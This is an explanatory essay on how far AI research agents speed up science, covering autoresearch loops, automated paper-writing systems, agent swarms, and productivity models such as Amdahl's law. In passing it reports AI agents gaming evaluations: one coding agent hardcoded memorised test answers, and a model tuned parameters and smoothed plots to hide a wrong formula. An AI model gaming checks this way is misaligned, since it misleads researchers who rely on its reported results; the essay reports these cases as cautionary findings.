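# Do AI coding and research agents change how research is done?

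## What a research project consists of, and which parts agents now do

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools such as a file editor, a command line and a web browser. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The loop can repeat hundreds of times with nobody watching, so an agent can work through a task with many steps. Since 2024, researchers have given agents a growing share of the work in fields where experiments run entirely on computers, most visibly in AI research. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as an autonomous research agent only if the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action in at least one stage of the research.

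### The steps of a project

A computational project has seven steps: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, interpreting the output, checking the results and writing them up. Language models, for instance, learn from large collections of text in which the same news story or licence notice turns up many times. A researcher might ask whether a small model would learn better with the repeats removed. A researcher who chooses this question is betting that nobody has answered it and that an experiment taking a few days on one graphics processor could answer it.

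The obvious design is to train the same model twice, once on the original text and once on a copy with the repeats removed, and compare how well each version predicts text that neither has seen. Removing repeats also shortens the text, so unless both models read the same number of words, the experiment will partly measure the effect of different amounts of training. Once the researcher has noticed this, the next steps are laborious but fairly clear. The researcher writes a script that finds the repeats, connects it to the training program, fixes whatever crashes, starts the runs and collects the numbers.

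Suppose the cleaned text gives an error one per cent lower. The researcher then repeats an identical run from a different random starting point to see how much the error varies by chance. If it moves by one per cent anyway, the experiment has not yet shown that cleaning helps. The researcher also has to check whether the script has a bug, whether another group has already published the answer, and whether the test text contains passages from the training text, because a model that saw those passages many times would score well from memory. The write-up should claim no more than the runs support, which here is a result about one small model and one collection of text.

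### Execution, taste and verification

Execution is the part of research that turns a chosen question into a result. It consists of writing and debugging the code, running the experiments and collecting the output. Research taste is the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out, and what to conclude from them afterwards.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician with three decades at Bell Laboratories behind him, made the best-known case for taste in choosing problems in a 1986 talk, "You and Your Research". He recalled asking the chemists at lunch what the important problems of their field were, and later why they were not working on them. Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, which ruled out time travel despite its enormous consequences. By that standard, when research takes less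 work to carry out, the set of problems that deserve attention changes, because more of them can be reasonably attacked.

Hamming was talking mostly about the choice of problems. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separate that choice from experimental taste, which is the ability to design experiments on a given question and interpret the results. In the example, deciding that repeated text deserves a week's work is problem choice, and noticing that the cleaned copy is shorter is experimental taste. They separate the two so that an evaluator can test experimental taste by giving models and human experts the same question and computing power and measuring how far each gets. On TasteVal's eight tasks, the best model has already overtaken human experts. Problem choice is much harder to score because the worth of a question may take years to show.

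Verification means establishing that a result is correct, that it is new and that it supports the claim based on it. A result may meet only some of these conditions. The one per cent result, for example, could be correct but already in the literature, or correct and new but not enough to support a claim about large models. Machines can do some of this work. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) find in *Research with AI Agents* that agents save the most time where a researcher can state the expected behaviour in advance and test for it automatically.

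How much of a research project agents can do depends on the kind of task. In a metric-scored task, such as lowering a model's error on a given text by whatever change works, a program can measure success. Progress on such tasks has been quick. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the top result on MLE-bench, which enters agents in machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% sixteen months later. In open-ended research, the investigator must also decide what would count as an answer. "Why do repeated passages hurt a model?" is open-ended because someone must work out what evidence would distinguish memorisation from wasted training time before any answer can be scored. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering for two AI projects but made little headway on the research questions.

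### The loop at its simplest

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, published *autoresearch*, a very small research loop that divides the work among three files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and nobody edits it. The second holds the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-language instructions that the human writes.

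The agent edits the training script, trains the model for five minutes on a single graphics processor and measures the validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. A lower number means better prediction. The agent keeps the change if the number falls; otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. The fixed time limit makes comparisons between large and small models fair, since a larger model gets through less text in five minutes. It also means that the best model on one machine may not be the best on another.

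In one overnight run, VentureBeat reported, the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the number from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a drop of just under 3%. A two-day run tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped. Applied together to a larger model, they cut the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This saving is better evidence than the gains on the smaller model, because after hundreds of comparisons against the same text, some apparent gains will be luck and would be unlikely to carry over. About one change in 35 helped, a rate that few people would tolerate if they had to write and run each experiment themselves.

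Critics replied that this was AutoML, the automated search for good model designs and settings that large laboratories had used for years. According to Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026), Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because here a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. The agent does have more freedom, since it can rewrite the whole script, while in AutoML an engineer fixes the range of possible changes beforehand. But the critics are partly right, because both methods need an automatic score to run. Karpathy described the same limit when he said that agents could take on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists work that has since extended this kind of optimisation to the later stages of model training, the systems that serve models to users, and the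 discovery of attacks on models.

In autoresearch, a person still chooses the question, the data, the time limit and the measure of success, and afterwards decides what the surviving changes are good for. The measure needs to be chosen carefully. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of loop applied to a practical problem, finding which verses of the Quran occur in a noisy speech transcript and dividing the transcript by verse. The researchers gave two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, three runs each with identical instructions. Codex's error was about a tenth of Claude's. But when the researchers read the programs, they found that each of Codex's had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, largely memorised answers to particular test items, while Claude's had none.

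The researchers then added a hidden test set, told both agents about it, stopped showing the expected answers in the error reports, and isolated the runs more tightly. The memorising stopped, and the gap in scores disappeared. Codex's method was slightly better than the other agent's at finding and dividing the verses in the hidden items, but with three runs per agent the comparison between products means little. The false result in the first round came from a loophole in the set-up, which was the part humans contributed, and it could not be detected from the score alone. On the hidden items, the best program from the second round had about a tenth of the hand-built system's error, and it has replaced that system in the working application.

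### Earlier attempts to automate research

Attempts to automate research long predate language models. In the 1970s, DENDRAL inferred the structure of molecules from measurements, and the Automated Mathematician searched for interesting concepts in elementary mathematics. BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, searched tables of numbers for combinations that stay constant. It recovered Kepler's third law from the distances and periods of the planets. People had chosen the variables and supplied clean data, so BACON automated only one part of interpretation.

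Robot scientists automated more of the research cycle. Ding and colleagues trace them to a 2004 system that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. In 2009 its successor, Adam, became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own, and in 2015 Eve applied the approach to finding new uses for existing drugs. These machines worked in narrow domains and logged each hypothesis in a form others could audit.

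In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI tried to automate the whole research project. The system described in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) started from a template, a short human-written program that already trained a small model. A language model proposed ideas, rated them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and dropped those that a literature search found too close to existing work. A coding assistant then changed the template and ran up to five rounds of experiments, with up to four attempts to repair a failure. The system wrote up the results as a conference paper and reviewed it. The whole process cost less than $15 per paper. The system's own automated reviewer scored some of the papers above the acceptance threshold of a leading conference. On real submissions, however, this reviewer accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for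 human reviewers. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) adds that the system's most favourable commentators had not tried it themselves.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that works without templates. It writes several versions of an experiment at once, sets aside for debugging any that crash, and builds on the most promising. It starts with a prototype, then moves through tuning and the main experiments to tests of what each component contributes. The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One, which reported that a proposed training penalty did not help, received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and that the team's own reviewers thought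 none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. It also reports that although the system ran the experiments and wrote the papers, the team picked out the most promising outputs by hand at each stage.

Even execution was unreliable at that time. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, May 2025) drew 461 tasks from 51 papers at leading AI conferences. Each task supplied a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code without the key scripts. The agents had to design the experiment, write and run it, and state a conclusion. They scored between 20% and 35% on single aspects such as the correctness of the design or the code, but the best agent got everything right, with code that ran, in only 0.5% of cases. Many of the faults were simple, such as programs that lacked an essential component or software that the agent had installed wrongly. Agents have since scored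 much higher, though on different tests. The best earned full marks on 20.6% of whole research workflows in *Apodex 1.1* (August 2026), and GPT-6 Astra resolved 72% of trials in *Autonomous Science Bench* (October 2026).

### The question and three answers

If agents can do most of the execution, they should shorten the question-to-experiment time, the time from stating a research question to having the first informative result on it. The question is how much they shorten it, and whether choosing questions and checking results then become the bottleneck, the step that limits the pace of the whole process. Some argue that this has already happened, because execution now takes little effort and progress depends on knowing what to ask and what to believe. Others argue that faster execution does little for the pace of research, because the slowest steps lie elsewhere. Still others expect agents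 to take over judgement and checking too, which would make any scarcity of human judgement temporary.

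## The view that execution is now cheap and judgement is scarce

People who hold this view mostly argue from their own recent work. They gave an agent coding, calculations or proofs that used to take them months, got the results within days, and then spent their time deciding what to believe and what to do next. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University write that "what is scarce is the attention needed to decide which results to trust". Lotz and Wenzel hold that the value of AI-assisted work arises "in its verification rather than in its generation". The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz argues in *Vibe physics*, an essay on Anthropic's website, that once technical skill is everywhere, "it's the taste to come up with good ideas that distinguishes great work".

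These quotations contain two claims. One is that checking results has become the bottleneck, and the other is that choosing questions has. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### A swarm with no ideas supplied

Gusev and Bernal Neira work on optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. In early 2026 they were building tools that had a person work closely with an AI, pointing it to the literature and checking each result before the work continued. They later decided that their involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait, and removed themselves from the process.

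Each of their runs began with a short statement of scope, which ranged from one topic in quantum algorithms for optimisation to the whole field of mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which deals with problems where some quantities must be whole numbers and the relations between them are curved. The agents usually started by building their own collection of papers. They had the field's software, full access to a computer and permission to install anything else they needed. The prompt gave them a standing instruction to "make real, correct, useful progress, and do not stop". It also told them to keep negative results and to treat a publishable result as a milestone. The agents picked the problems, and the two researchers supplied no scientific ideas and corrected none of the science.

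A fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review and approve every result. Agents running one company's model also checked work done with the other company's model, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. When the researchers asked for a paper, five fresh agents reviewed every stage of the writing, and the cycle repeated until no major issue remained.

Most runs used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been public since July 2026. All the runs used one machine and four ordinary subscriptions, which together cost $800 a month. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000. Within a day, the agents in one run had written more notes than the researchers could read in a week. The researchers estimated that most of the calendar time was spent waiting for usage limits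 to reset.

By 25 September the agents had produced material for 45 papers, including 22 complete drafts, along with proposals for eight programmes of laboratory experiments.

| Field | Potential papers | Complete drafts | Pages | One of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | 22 | 14 | 937 | A published conjecture about approximating products of variables is false |
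| Quantum interior-point methods | 15 | 5 | 567 | In the hard cases studied, the main obstacle is often loading data and reading out answers |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 | 49 | A smaller heat bath than earlier work required is enough for certain systems |
| Transport theory | 2 | 1 | 54 | Knowing where defects lie changes how fast dispersion falls as surface mobility rises |
| Aggregation kinetics | 2 | 1 | 59 | Sharp bounds for a model of particles that clump and break apart |
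| Heterogeneous catalysis | 8 experimental programmes | none | 33 | Proposals only; nobody has run the experiments |

Most of these drafts make advances of ordinary size. The thermodynamics draft, for example, is about how large a heat bath must be before a system of size N behaves as though the bath were infinite. Earlier work had shown that a bath of order N² is enough. According to the draft, the exact scale is N^(3/2) for the systems it studies. A few drafts are more ambitious, including one with claimed resolutions of three published conjectures.

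The researchers checked part of the output and found no major scientific errors themselves. The agents were the first to find every error the researchers know of, including some major ones. In one case, the agents built a program that certifies lower bounds for standard optimisation problems and reported success on 269 of 289 problems. In a later audit, another agent found that the certificate checker was accepting steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the checker and withdrew the claim. When they rechecked the old records, 188 bounds passed, and a new run then certified 203. The audit supports using fresh agents as reviewers, although earlier checks had missed the inflated figure. Some other results have computer-checked proofs, but the researchers had not yet confirmed that the formal statements match what the drafts claim.

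The researchers estimate that one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review the 53 papers and programmes at three days each. Nobody has timed such a review, and the researchers think three days is short for a careful check of a full draft. But even half that estimate is much longer than the few weeks the agents took to produce the material. A survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain also found the bottleneck moving towards checking.

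Gusev and Bernal Neira expect the drafts to do about as well as a batch of human submissions, though they call this an expectation and not a finding. They do not claim that all the results are correct or new, or estimate what share is sound. They also leave open whether agents review as well as people do, because no person independently reviewed the work in which the agents caught their own mistakes.

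The experiment gives much less support to the claim that choosing questions has become the bottleneck. The agents chose the problems, and the researchers judge most of the output to be solid work of ordinary importance. If that judgement survives a full review, agents can already choose ordinary questions well enough, and human choice would be the bottleneck only for more important ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira see that this affects their own role, since a researcher who only names a topic is an intermediary, and anyone who wants the results could pay the model's developer directly.

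### Proofs waiting for readers

Mathematicians ran into the same imbalance in 2026. For about a year, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working with Claude and OpenAI's Codex on whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time. They extended work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa from fluids driven by an irregular force to fluids driven by a smooth one. By mid-August they had proofs for the Boussinesq equations and the three-dimensional Euler equations, and on 7 September they posted the proofs with computer-checked versions. They held back a further result on a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weakened viscosity because they had not finished verifying it.

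According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Buckmaster thinks the theorems matter less than the fact that one mathematician working with a language model can now do this much in a month, and the consequences for teaching, credit, refereeing and how people use their attention. He called for "serious and unhurried discussion about where to go from here". The collaboration had lasted about a year, so the month presumably excludes much of the time spent finding a workable approach.

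The day after Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their proofs, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved breakdown for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, with a smooth external force, in 88 hours. Buckmaster says the run began after word of the pair's progress had reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. The dispute is about credit, but it also bears on the value of judgement. If a rumour that an approach was working were enough to direct ten thousand agents, knowing which approach to try would be the most valuable part of the work, but it would also be very easy to copy.

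Terence Tao gave the general argument in a lecture published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Mathematicians say they want to solve problems, but they also want to know that the solutions are correct and to understand them. Tao therefore divides problem-solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it, and canonicalising it, which means settling it into the form that later generations learn. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes his observation that "only the first was ever an explicit goal of the community". Mathematicians had little need to name the others while proofs were hard to find, because someone who had spent years on a proof could usually explain it.

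AI has made it faster to generate proofs and, with the help of proof assistants, to verify them. Tao calls its record on explanation "decidedly mixed". He expected that a computer might soon certify a proof of some major theorem "that no human understands well enough to explain". He also expects AI to become considerably better at explanation, but warns that an explanation can be too polished, because the small "mistakes" in a human account sometimes help the reader. He distrusts sheer volume because generative AI "optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory output", and an output that looks satisfactory may not be correct.

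*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a project that fits this account, on Banach spaces, a kind of space central to mathematical analysis. AI made plausible arguments much easier to produce than to check, because someone had to confirm that every step was right and that every cited theorem applied. According to the paper, this bottleneck could shrink substantially if translating arguments into formal proofs took little effort, but explaining and digesting the arguments would then hold up the work instead.

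Tao leaves out where good questions come from. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points out that his stages describe what happens to a piece of mathematics after somebody has claimed it. It argues that when machines can verify, the scarce thing is knowing whose intuition to trust and what is worth formalising. The Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska similarly sees the value of mathematics in asking meaningful questions and understanding the answers, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

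### What a physicist added

Schwartz has described in detail what an expert still contributes. Anthropic published both of his essays and he has been working there as a visiting researcher, so he is hardly neutral. He does, however, spend much of the first essay on the model's failures.

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle physics. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. The standard approximations give nonsensical results at one point in the distribution of that number, and the project was to correct the prediction there. He chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, with established methods and a clear end, which he was confident he could solve himself. His rule was to give instructions only in text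 and never edit a file.

A single prompt asking for the whole paper failed on every leading model. Schwartz then had three models draft and merge a 102-task plan, and Claude worked through the tasks in order. By the end of the third day he had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references, and it soon looked professional.

When Schwartz read it, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match, without finding the errors that caused the mismatch. In a plot meant to show the uncertainty of the prediction, Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty as too large and then smoothed the curve. The most serious mistake was in the central formula, which Claude had carried over unchanged from a different physical system. All the later results depended on that formula. It looked natural, and Schwartz did not spot the problem right away. He spent hours working out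 what was wrong, after which Claude fixed it in response to one short prompt.

He also had OpenAI's and Google's models check the calculations. They caught some errors, but he found a few places where all three models had missed terms. He had to tell Claude which of the field's standard tests to apply. Once he named a test, Claude ran it in about five minutes, while a student who did not know how might have needed two weeks.

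Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. It took two weeks, which is six to eleven times faster than his estimate for working alone, so the tenfold gain he reports is near the top of that range. The speed-up is based on a guess, because he never did the project the slow way.

The models in the swarm experiment are much newer than Claude Opus 4.5 and may make fewer mistakes of this kind. But Schwartz's draft also looked finished within days, and an expert initially missed its worst error, so there is reason to be cautious about a partial check of 1,699 pages that has found nothing major.

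Schwartz thinks that, in choosing problems, the models have plenty of creativity but lack "a sense of which paths might be fruitful before walking them". *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how he later stopped trying to overcome the model's weaknesses and looked for problems that suited its strengths. The result was BootLoops, an open-source toolkit for exact calculations. *BootLoops* (2026) makes clear that none of the individual methods is new. Its contribution is to gather methods from several fields into working programs that a language model can operate under human supervision.

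Execution had become very fast by then. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Claude reproduced the results of one of Schwartz's papers in about twenty minutes, when the original code had taken him weeks to write. Claude also told him about a better algorithm he had not known.

Schwartz then had Claude look for problems outside physics, and the search led to an equation that the ecologist Rampal Etienne had published in 2005. The equation tests neutral theory, the proposal that chance births, deaths and migration alone can explain how a forest's mix of tree species changes. Ecologists had not been able to solve it at scale. The new calculation, applied to tree counts from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, indicated that the mix of species changes 4.5 times faster than the theory allows.

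Schwartz was excited and took the result to James O'Dwyer, an expert on neutral theory. O'Dwyer admired the technical feat but expected many ecologists to be unimpressed, because they already knew, less precisely, that chance alone could not account for the changes in a real forest. He proposed subtracting the neutral prediction from the data and studying what is left, which should reflect selection, competition and differences between species. He and Schwartz built a model on that idea.

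According to Zinner, the result of almost every project outside physics was technically correct but became interesting only after a specialist steered it. Claude was better at finding connections than at judging their value, and it favoured old, much-cited debates. It often overrates results in Schwartz's own field, where he can tell, but in other fields he needs someone like O'Dwyer. In three months Schwartz accumulated 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, and in October 2026 he was still exploring and verifying all of them.

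*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes running a model over the published data and code of 4,452 economics articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices and developed extensions for 923. Someone still has to decide which discrepancies matter and which extensions would interest an economist.

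The ecology case is good evidence that expert judgement adds value, but O'Dwyer applied his after seeing the result of the calculation. Predicting which idea will work is harder, and may be less necessary when ideas take little effort to test.

### When trying everything replaces choosing

Suppose a research group has 100 candidate ideas, of which 5 are good, and one experiment shows whether an idea is good. The group can run only 5 experiments. If it chooses ideas at random, it will find 5 × 5/100 = 0.25 good ideas on average. If its taste is good enough to rank the ideas perfectly, it will find all 5, which is 20 times as many.

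Now suppose agents make experiments ten times cheaper, so the group can afford 50. Choosing at random finds 2.5 good ideas on average. Perfect ranking still finds 5, because there are only 5 to find, so its advantage over random choice drops to a factor of 2. With 100 experiments, the group can test every idea and will find all 5 good ones whatever its taste.

Being able to run more experiments does not always make taste more valuable. In this example, perfect ranking finds 0.95 more good ideas than chance does with one experiment, 4.75 more with five, and 2.5 more with fifty. The gain from taste grows until the group can test as many ideas as there are good ones, then shrinks.

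Some research already requires little judgement about which ideas to try. Karpathy's autoresearch loop tried hundreds of changes, so nobody had to guess in advance which few would help. Guessing correctly would have saved little more than computing time.

Defenders of taste can reply that the pool of ideas will not stay at 100. Suppose it grows to 1,000, of which 50 are good, and the group runs 50 experiments. Random choice again finds 2.5 good ideas on average, while perfect ranking finds all 50, so the advantage of perfect ranking over random choice is back to a factor of 20. When there are at least as many experiments as good ideas, this factor equals the number of ideas divided by the number of experiments. Taste therefore keeps its advantage if the pool grows as fast as the number of experiments the group can run.

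There is some reason to expect the pool of problems to grow, since easier execution brings more of them within reach, as Hamming's standard implies. Schwartz now runs four or five projects at once and spends the time he has gained on ambitious problems, most of which fail. But one physicist's experience doesn't show how fast the pool grows across a field. Ranking problems may also become harder as the pool grows. Lotz and Wenzel cite Tao's warning about a "flattening of the difficulty profile", in which researchers who can hand any question to a model lose their feel for which questions are hard and which are worth the effort.

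The example also assumes that nobody has to check the results of an experiment. That is true in autoresearch, where a program reads the score. If a person had to check each result, at the three days per item that Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed, 50 experiments would take 150 working days to review and 5 would take 15. The group that tries ideas at random would spend ten times as long reviewing results and find half as many good ideas. It would also be wrong more often. If one bad idea in twenty looks good by chance, its 50 experiments would yield about 2.5 real successes and 2.4 false ones, and the group would need to do further work to tell them apart. A group that ranked ideas perfectly would avoid this problem because it would never test a bad one.

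Not all experiments are cheap, either. The Navier–Stokes run used about 130 billion output tokens, which by an outside estimate would cost a customer several million to about ten million dollars, so few groups could afford to try fifty such problems. The swarm on subscriptions had a usage limit, so writing papers and formalising proofs left fewer tokens for new results. The researchers roughly estimate that writing up took more tokens than obtaining the results. In catalysis, the agents screened more than thirty directions and ranked four laboratory programmes, but someone still has to run those programmes in a laboratory. For a group that can afford only five such experiments, the factor of 20 applies again.

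## The view that faster execution does little for the pace of research

People who hold this view accept that agents write code quickly but doubt that this makes research much faster, because every project has other steps that take as long as before. Researchers still have to decide what to ask, wait for runs to finish and check the output, and in many fields they also have to grow cells or mix chemicals. As coding gets faster, these steps take up a larger share of a project's total time.

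### Amdahl's law

The argument comes from computer design. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl considered how much faster a program can run when many processors share the work. They can share only part of it, since some steps need the result of the step before. Suppose the shared part takes up a fraction p of the original running time and becomes s times faster. If the whole program used to take one hour, the other part still takes 1 − p hours and the shared part now takes p/s. The program therefore runs faster by a factor of

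1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This factor stays below 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. If the processors can share 40% of the program, the program will never run more than 1.67 times as fast.

The same arithmetic applies to an invented research project that lasts 20 weeks, 8 of them spent on coding.

| Weeks spent on | Without agents | Coding ten times faster | Coding takes no time | Coding ten times faster, checking and writing up by half |
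|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and design | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Running experiments | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Checking and writing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 12.8 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.35 |

An agent that codes ten times faster saves 7.2 weeks, and one that codes a hundred times faster would save only another five days. The last column includes time for the extra checking needed when nobody on the project wrote the code.

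According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review then became a bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by taking on the new work of building tools to monitor the agents.

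Amdahl's law gives the time needed to finish one project whose steps are done in sequence. Agents speed up research more by other measures. In the example, the runs finish after 8.8 weeks instead of 16, so the question-to-experiment time falls by a factor of at least 1.8. The researcher can also work on other projects during the five weeks of running. The other steps take 15 weeks without an agent and 7.8 with one, so a researcher who always has another project to work on could finish 1.9 times as many in a year, given enough computers. John Gustafson made a similar point about Amdahl's law in 1988 when he observed that people with faster machines tend to take on larger problems. Nearly doubling a researcher's output is a large gain by most standards, so the arithmetic is better evidence that the gain has a limit than that it is small.

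### When code replaces other work

Amdahl's law also assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of code. When code takes little effort, researchers may use more of it to save effort elsewhere, for instance by running twenty versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that calculates total output from the amount of each input.

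The most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. For research it could read

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If β is a half, doubling the code raises output by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. A more general formula, the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), adds a number σ that sets how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0 the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without more of everything else. At high values they are like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1.

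Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI agents, applied both functions to Anthropic's eightfold increase in code (Kwa 2026) to estimate researcher uplift. This is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output with computing power held fixed. He assumed that coding used to take half of working time, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and that AI helps with nothing else. Cobb-Douglas then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. If coding had taken 40% of working time, as in the invented project, the uplift would be 2.3.

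The value of σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work, matters very little because Kwa starts from how much code people produced rather than how fast they can produce it. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would move time from coding to whatever was holding them up, and could still produce eight times as much code only if agents had made each hour of coding enormously more productive. The extra code would add little, but the hours saved would go into other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers would spend most of their time on it. Part of the eightfold increase would then come from more hours of coding and less of it from faster coding, but each gain in speed would be worth more.

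| σ | Increase in code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* lets readers vary σ and watch the two effects cancel. They cancel because 8 happens to be close to e², about 7.4, which is the growth factor in code output at which uplift stops depending on σ near σ = 1. If output had grown fortyfold, the same three values of σ would give uplifts of about 3.6, 6.3 and 11.

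The eightfold figure does conflict with the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, σ = 0. If coding took no time, researchers who used to spend half the week on it could do twice as much of everything else, and would need only twice as much code, not eight times as much. Kwa concludes that code must be able to replace other work to some extent. One reader of his note suggested instead that if code obviously cannot replace much other work, people must be writing a lot of code that research does not need.

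Kwa gives three reasons why the true uplift might be below 2. First, agents may use more lines than people to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Second, people now use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Researchers at METR, for example, have built web pages for watching long agent runs and redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Third, researchers may spend too much time coding because it has become fun.

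He also tried a version in which agents speed up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. The uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It falls further, to between 1.8 and 2.1, if AI code is also 1.83 times as wordy. His central estimate is about 2.5.

Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Nate Rush thinks it is unwise to conclude so much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has almost no value, he says, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8. By Kwa's formula, that would make the uplift about 1.6. Other readers objected that much of Anthropic's new code goes into products, which win customers without advancing research, and that staff may write more code because it is easy to count. One developer reported testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure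 "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The dispute could narrow if Anthropic measured how much of the code its researchers go on to use.

### When computing power is the limit

A researcher who works 2.8 times as fast still has the same processors to run experiments on. To allow for this, Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

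research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Here "labour" means how fast researchers work. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

The exponents are guesses. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt also considers an exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible, which would make research 2.1 or 1.4 times as fast. He estimates that a third of progress in AI comes from training models with more computing power rather than from better methods, so making research 1.77 times as fast would make AI as a whole advance about 1.5 times as fast. His low-confidence guess at the uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was only 1.55, which under the same formula would make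 research less than 1.3 times as fast.

Faster coding does not shorten training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that researchers may need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. It also describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave only an 18% chance that, in the next few years, six years of AI progress would be made in two, even if AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

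Kwa does not find a factor of 1.77 reassuring. He notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research speed by about another 1.6 annually. The resource that limits agents in AI research is therefore growing fast, which is seldom true in a biology laboratory.

### Whether agents find only the easy results

These calculations add up all research as if it were one product. If agents mostly supply the easier part of research, a researcher could produce much more while the field advances only a little. *Does AI speed up research?*, an essay Iyer wrote with another research assistant, makes this argument by dividing empirical research into five stages: taste, data analysis, experiments, writing and publication.

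According to the essay, data analysis gains a lot because it is largely code whose results people can check. Writing gains modestly, as drafting takes hours instead of days. Publication could get worse, because journals receive more papers when they take less effort to write, while the number of reviewers stays much the same. Peer review already takes more than 100 days on average, about 3.4 million papers appeared in 2025, and over 70% of scholars turn down invitations to review because the article is outside their specialism. Taste gains least, and the essay concludes that it limits the overall pace of research.

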